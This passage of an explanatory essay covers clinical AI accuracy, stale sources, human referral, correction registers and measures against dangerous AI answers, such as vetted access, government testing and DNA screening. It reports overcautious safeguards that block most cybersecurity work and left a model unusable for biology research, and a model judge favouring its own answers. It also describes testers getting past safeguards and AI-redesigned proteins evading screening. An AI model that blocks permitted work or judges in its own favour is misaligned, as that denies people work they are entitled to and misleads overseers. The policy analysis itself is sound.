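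Doctors already use tools of this kind. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them and 20 general models on 100 cases that general doctors had sent to specialists, and on 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists had rated the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools, which retrieve medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. They also differ from general chatbots in their instructions and tuning, so the study can't show how much of their advantage comes from the sources.

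*Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) describes MIRROR, a system that could draw only on peer-reviewed guidelines and leading clinical literature. It scored 87.5% on a specialist examination in endocrinology, the medicine of hormones. The best general model scored 12.9 points lower, and the human reference score was 62.3%. When people checked MIRROR's citations by hand, every one was accurate. But examiners tend to write questions that the standard guidelines can answer, and these suit MIRROR better than patients' less tidy questions would.

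In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare unlabelled answers to real clinical questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that doctors consult more than a million times a day. For accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than the other one, by about 25 percentage points. OpenEvidence also did best on source quality.

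However, OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and supplied the questions, which came from its own users. On questions from another collection, its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. The doctors typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which is enough time to spot a dubious dose but hardly enough to look up every claim. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts compared four research tools on 100 medical questions and chose OpenEvidence's answers less often than those of DeepER-Med, the system the study introduced. Retrieval from medical sources seems to help, but these studies are not reliable evidence of which product does it best.

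Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. A company that used a model to settle disagreements between other models would have the same problem.

### When the passage is real and the answer is wrong

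A passage can support a claim and still mislead, most simply because it is out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the EBU and BBC's study of news answers, includes Copilot's statement that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 news story, so the claim would have passed a check against the cited passage, even though by 2025 Sweden was a member and NATO had 32 members.

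The reverse happens in tax law, where a question about an earlier year needs the earlier text. *GT-FENG* (2026) tested 11 models on amounts of money in tax articles that had changed over time. When the models could search only the current versions, 79.5% of their wrong answers matched an amount that appeared in another version of the article but not in the one that applied. The models could therefore have cited a genuine legal text for most of their wrong answers, though this figure doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

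Supplying the newer text may not be enough. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models an old recommendation and its date, in some tests together with evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the new advice. The models often failed to update the recommendation. An edited collection therefore needs someone to remove old editions or label them clearly, much as a librarian removes outdated books from the shelves.

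An answer can also pass the citation check and still leave out something important. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted were omissions, such as not mentioning a test the patient needed. A second model may be more useful than a citation check for finding omissions, because it can add a step that the first one left out. Wu and colleagues found that general models did better in teams, and *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports improvement when councils of four models discussed eye cases.

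An assistant that searches a limited collection can also wrongly treat missing information as evidence. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* classes this as an error of logic. A canning assistant that found no warning about a recipe in its guides could similarly call the recipe safe.

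Readers may be less alert to such errors when the source is famous. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for a publishers' association. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the AI's answer, compared with about 25% when they felt neutral about the source. The association has an interest in showing that publishers' names are valuable. But if the result is right, citing a respected source for a claim it doesn't support is worse than citing nothing, and a company should be more reluctant to skip the fourth step than any other.

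Canning would suit this design well because tested guides exist and heating times rarely change. But whoever chooses the guides becomes a gatekeeper again, and can leave out good ones.

### Passing the question to a person

Some questions are too dangerous to leave to any model. If a parent types that a child has just eaten a wild mushroom, a system built for referral would recognise the emergency, give any urgent instructions and connect the parent to a poison centre, passing on the conversation and any photograph. The centre's staff could also ask what else the child ate, which the parent may not have thought to mention. The system could refer less urgent questions to a clinician or a librarian. This design restores referral and gives the user a named person to hold responsible.

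Poison centres have long taken calls about mushrooms, and health librarians often refer readers to someone else. Similarly, in an electronic consultation, a general doctor writes to a specialist, who advises from the patient's records. Having a general chatbot automatically refer users to one of these services, with the conversation attached, is still mostly a proposal.

The best evidence about adding a person comes from a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, although it tested doctors on written cases, not members of the public seeking help. Each of 101 American doctors wrote plans for six of the specialist cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. They did better when they could use AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who used AI averaged fewer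 than two exchanges per conversation.

So a referral to someone who isn't a specialist in the problem can replace a good answer with a worse one. But the doctors also thought of appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed, and Wu and colleagues calculated that plans combining both sets of suggestions would have beaten those of either the doctors or the AI alone. We would expect this if people and models make partly different mistakes, which is a better reason to involve a person than a general belief that people are more careful. A doctor who can examine the patient has a further advantage that written cases don't measure.

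Waiting for a person can be dangerous too. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommended doing nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the AI systems. The cases came from doctors who had already decided they needed a specialist, so the figure would be lower for everyday worries. If someone can't get an appointment for a month, a chatbot that only recommends seeing a doctor may do more harm than one that also gives imperfect advice. For a suspected poisoning, even an hour's wait is too long, and only a service that answers the telephone immediately is useful.

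Staff are the main cost. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million health questions a day and refers 1% of them to professionals, who spend ten minutes on each. That takes about 16,700 hours of work a day, or 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and at $50 an hour it costs roughly $300 million a year. If the company referred every question on which two models disagreed, 10.8% in the earlier illustration, it would need about 22,500 people. A company can afford to refer only a small share of questions, so the system has to choose carefully which ones to refer.

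The system will sometimes misjudge whom to refer. A person who uploads a photograph and asks "What mushroom is that?" may just be curious or may be about to cook it. If the system refers both kinds of user, most will learn to ignore the advice. A referral also works only if the user follows it, which the poisoned Doubao user apparently did not.

### A public record of mistakes, and a message to those who saw them

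Two models, a good collection and a careful doctor will still let some false answers through. Google removed its misleading liver test summaries without a public notice. A company could restore public correction in four steps:

1. It confirms that an answer was wrong, perhaps after a complaint.
2. It searches its stored conversations for other answers with the same mistake.
3. It publishes an entry with the false statement, the correct one, the dates and the number of people affected.
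4. It sends a message to each person who received the false answer.

The closest existing thing to such a record comes from outside the AI companies. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts errors into 38 kinds and illustrates them with real answers, naming the assistant, the question and the broadcaster that caught the mistake. In one example, ChatGPT said the UK and Europe had had only seven cases of bird flu, but that was the number for the UK alone. Because the broadcasters chose what to include, no AI company could leave out an embarrassing entry. But the broadcasters could examine only the roughly 3,000 answers they had requested themselves, and they could not reach anyone else who had received the same false number.

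Searching stored conversations is also possible now. Anthropic searched its contractors' chats in 2026, though for dangerous requests rather than factual mistakes. A public register of a company's false answers, and messages to the people who received them, are still proposals, with no trials to report.

As an invented example of how the messages might work, suppose 50,000 people ask a chatbot for a heating time and 1,000 of them get a dangerous one. A program searches the conversations, finds 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 1% of the right ones. The company then warns 900 people who need it and 490 who don't. That is a good result for a jar of beans, since a needless warning only wastes a few minutes. The same result would be worse for a medicine if some of the 490 stopped taking the correct dose.

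The message also has to arrive in time. Home-canned beans may sit in a cupboard for months, so a warning two weeks later could prevent botulism. People usually eat wild mushrooms within a day or two, so a correction would help mainly by telling someone who was poisoned but feels better to go to hospital anyway.

Some people would never get the message, because they had used the chatbot without an account or deleted the conversation. Others wouldn't read it, just as many oncologists don't read journals' corrections. The search also depends on the company keeping private questions, including those about illness, long enough to find the error. Someone who asked a chatbot about a symptom because it was more private than asking a librarian may not want a message about that symptom months later.

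The company's interests are probably a bigger obstacle. A detailed entry in a public register would help an injured user sue, particularly where courts treat an AI answer as the company's own words. A company that kept an honest register would also look less reliable than a rival that kept none. Requiring every company to keep one would remove that disadvantage, and outside auditors with access to a sample of conversations could check whether each register was complete.

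## Designs that could restrain dangerous answers

A company can't take back a correct answer from someone who wants to build a weapon, though it can later correct a mistake such as a wrong heating time. Barriers against hazardous information therefore have to work before the answer arrives, or at a later step that the person still has to complete. The company that sells the answers controls the refusal training and classifiers, and it can also check who is asking. Governments, DNA suppliers and rival companies can add their own barriers.

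### Checking who is asking

The advisers on the bird flu papers wanted to give the full details only to scientists who needed them, but no agency would check who qualified. AI companies now run such checks themselves. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of the public Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

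The public versions are restrictive. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic admits that their safeguards block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender find a weakness also help a criminal exploit it. A defender who wants fewer blocks goes through these steps, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

1. The applicant opens a paid account and applies as an individual or an organisation.
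2. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the security work and, for higher levels of access, sends evidence of it.
4. Anthropic grants a level of access or refuses. It aims to decide within two days for the lowest level and two weeks for the next.
5. Anthropic normally keeps the user's conversations so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

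OpenAI has similar programmes, including one for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of the work |
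| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also a record of authorised attack testing, and staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |
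| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | Legitimate research to improve health, and strong security |

These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend to do. At the lowest level, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own description of the work. Eligibility for the next level is harder to fake, because a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

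Credential checks cannot rule out misuse by a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed almost any test of identity and affiliation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* partly addresses this risk by requiring the institution to name someone who watches for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that its checks on security workers are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

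Dangerous applicants are probably rare, so most of the people rejected, even by careful checks, will be honest. Suppose 20,000 honest researchers and 10 dangerous ones apply, and the company rejects 5% of the honest and 80% of the dangerous. It keeps out 8 dangerous people and 1,000 honest ones. That could still be justified if the harm is a pandemic, but 1,000 honest researchers would go without answers they wanted.

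### Researchers without an institution

Biologists who work alone have the fewest options. OpenAI's biology programmes accept only organisations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research.

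Security researchers do better, since both companies accept individuals. But OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says they need a paid plan and a physical security key. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one researcher complained that OpenAI kept refusing him after he had passed its identity check, and that support staff had no way to pursue his case. Anthropic had approved him immediately. One complaint can't show how common such refusals are, but it does show that two companies can judge the same person differently, and that he could turn to Anthropic when OpenAI refused him.

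Even an established organisation may not qualify. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about applicants in places where a government could force them to hand over their access.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that universities and research institutes do more of the vetting by vouching for their own biologists, as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. Software would then screen the model's output, and another system would look for suspicious patterns of use. The paper argues that filters can't recognise every new biological threat because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do.

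A university knows its staff better than an AI company can, but a scientist between jobs has no institution to ask, and an institution may itself be the source of the danger. One of the projects that worried Anthropic in September 2026 was to take place at a military institute, which would presumably have vouched for its own scientists. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that the blocked users had also tried to hide the purpose of their work.

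Anyone who fails these checks can download an open-weight model instead. Vetted access therefore restrains people only to the extent that the restricted model is better than the best open one. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and the version before it scored 61.7%, so an attacker with a slightly older model may be noticeably worse off, but only until an open model catches up.

### Testing by outsiders

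Vetting changes who gets the answers, but in most of these programmes the company still decides. Outside testers are more independent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test unreleased models that companies share with them. They measure what a model can do, sometimes with its safeguards turned off, and then try to get past the safeguards. They report the weaknesses they find, and the company decides what to fix.

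OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI also sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

Outside testers with no product to sell are likely to notice some things that the company's staff miss. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and neither body can stop a release by itself. If a company disagreed with the institute about a biological risk, it could still launch the model.

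### How a voluntary framework acquired a veto

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that Trump could not have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have blocked him if he had tried.

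Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which govern what foreigners may receive, to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public and its partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the new safeguards the company added in response. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned to the public at the start of July.

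On 26 June OpenAI also released GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Approval for a wider launch came 12 days later. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Agreement between political opponents is better evidence than either opinion alone, and OpenAI's obedience two weeks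 after the action against Anthropic also supports their conclusion.

| Who | Power over a release | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can always hold a model back | Its own tests and any it commissions |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Its own tests of models that companies share |
| CAISI | None by itself | Its own tests of models that companies share |
| US Commerce Department | Forced two models out of use in June 2026 through export controls | Criteria not published |

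Outsiders can't judge whether these decisions were right without knowing what the officials were looking for. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and never hired the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no public rule would stop a president from approving a friend's model and blocking a critic's.

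### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want the law to govern such decisions. In July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation says this version would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

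The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the new version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. None was law as of early December.

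If a company needs approval to release a model, a slow or understaffed regulator will usually block too much, because the company has to wait. If the regulator must instead step in to stop a release, the model reaches the public by default, and the usual mistake is letting a danger through. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says a proposed check before release would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

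For open-weight models, a test before release is the last chance to act. A regulator can order Anthropic to switch Fable off, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, any more than Rodale could recall a recipe a reader had written down. American law also has little power over a Chinese developer that publishes weights from China. RANE warns that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals, which would leave more people using models that no American official had tested.

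### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to turn a dangerous answer into a virus may need to buy DNA made to order. Many laboratories do this routinely, sending a sequence to a company that makes the DNA and posts it back. Companies that screen their orders generally work like this:

1. They check who the customer is and whether the order fits the customer's work.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
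3. A biologist examines any worrying match and may ask the customer to explain it.
4. The company sends the DNA or refuses, and may report the order to the authorities.

This barrier works whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an open-weight model or a library book. The DNA company is also separate from the AI company and uses different software and evidence, so the two layers are fairly independent.

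Screening does not cover all DNA synthesis. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that has promised to screen orders, have long estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. A buyer they refuse can look for a seller outside the group. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so no supplier checks what they make.

The rules have been weaker than the danger suggests. A 2024 American framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind every seller. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

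With the FBI's knowledge, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the screening by placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus. The team reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled them. This is a poor result, although the test measured only one kind of deception and the fragments were harmless by themselves.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested the screening software by using AI to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Some of the programs missed many of them. The programs' makers then improved their software, and it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so how dangerous they are is unknown. The researchers used openly available design tools, so open models can weaken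 this layer too, by producing sequences that it doesn't recognise.

The study is also a good example of outside testing. Before publishing, the researchers warned the software's makers and let them repair it, and they limited access to the riskiest details. Screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and most people who use a chatbot would never notice it. It seems the best value of the barriers that don't depend on an AI company, provided every seller has to take part.

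### Warning other companies

A user whom Anthropic bans can open an account with a rival, and the service it banned in May 2026 was already using a rival. Companies could warn one another about users they ban. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses and threats. A shared list of dangerous users would go further than that agreement.

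Sharing warnings makes rival companies work like a chain of independent checkers. Suppose three companies each detect 60% of dangerous users, independently. A dangerous user who tries all three will escape detection by at least one of them 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If a warning from any one company leads all three to ban the user, the user gets through only when all three miss, which happens 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

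Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If three companies each wrongly ban 2% of honest virologists and don't share bans, fewer than one in 100,000 lose access to all three. If every ban applies at all three companies, 5.9% do. A company that receives a warning should therefore check its own evidence before banning anyone, even though this gives up some of the protection.

Another objection to companies sharing warnings about users is privacy. A useful warning has to identify a person and give some reason for concern, so a question that someone asked one company in confidence would reach its competitors. The companies could share only limited information, such as payment details and the general type of threat, but then the recipient would be less likely to spot an error. The user should also be able to see the accusation and respond to it, except perhaps while the police are investigating.

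Competition law is also an obstacle, because rivals who agree not to serve a customer may be organising an illegal boycott. They can reduce the risk by exchanging only facts and deciding separately how to act. An American law already protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions about money laundering. A 2015 law gave companies similar protection when they exchanged technical signs of cyberattacks, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. The 2015 law was not written for suspicious questions about biological viruses, so AI companies would probably want a law of their own.

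A warning list can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home. It also does little to stop people who change identities, like the operator who returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

### What readers would give up

Librarians kept readers' questions confidential, and people could read about viruses without showing ID. Identity checks on chatbots remove that privacy for some questions. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers allows it to store a scan of a person's ID, a photograph or video, and measurements of their face. Anthropic also keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default. A leak or a court order could then connect a person's name to questions they would not have asked a librarian aloud.

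People may ask less if they know their questions are kept on file. A journalist investigating a germ laboratory has good reason not to give her questions to a company that works closely with the government, and she may not fit any of the approved categories of user.

Government control over model releases could also be abused for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might at first concern safety and later what a model may say about politics. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. Both abuses are hypothetical, but the secrecy of the present framework would make them hard to detect.

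Defenders of these programmes can reply that the restrictions affect few people. Anyone can ask most questions about biology, such as how a vaccine works, without showing an ID. The programmes also restrict a kind of help that libraries did not give. Hauptman's librarians found him books about explosives, but they did not spend weeks solving his problems as they arose. A modest loss of privacy seems justified for that kind of help, though it would not be for ordinary questions about poisonous mushrooms or bomb disposal.

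This reply is convincing only if the gates cover few questions, and a company that fears a scandal may extend them to more. Governments can also find new uses for a list of people who asked about viruses, long after the original reason for collecting it has gone.

In 1979 the editors of The Progressive could argue their case before a judge, who published his reasons, and they could appeal his decision. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Companies could keep their identity checks and still let an outside body hear appeals, restore access and publish how often the companies were wrong. That body would need to read some private conversations, but far fewer than the companies already keep.
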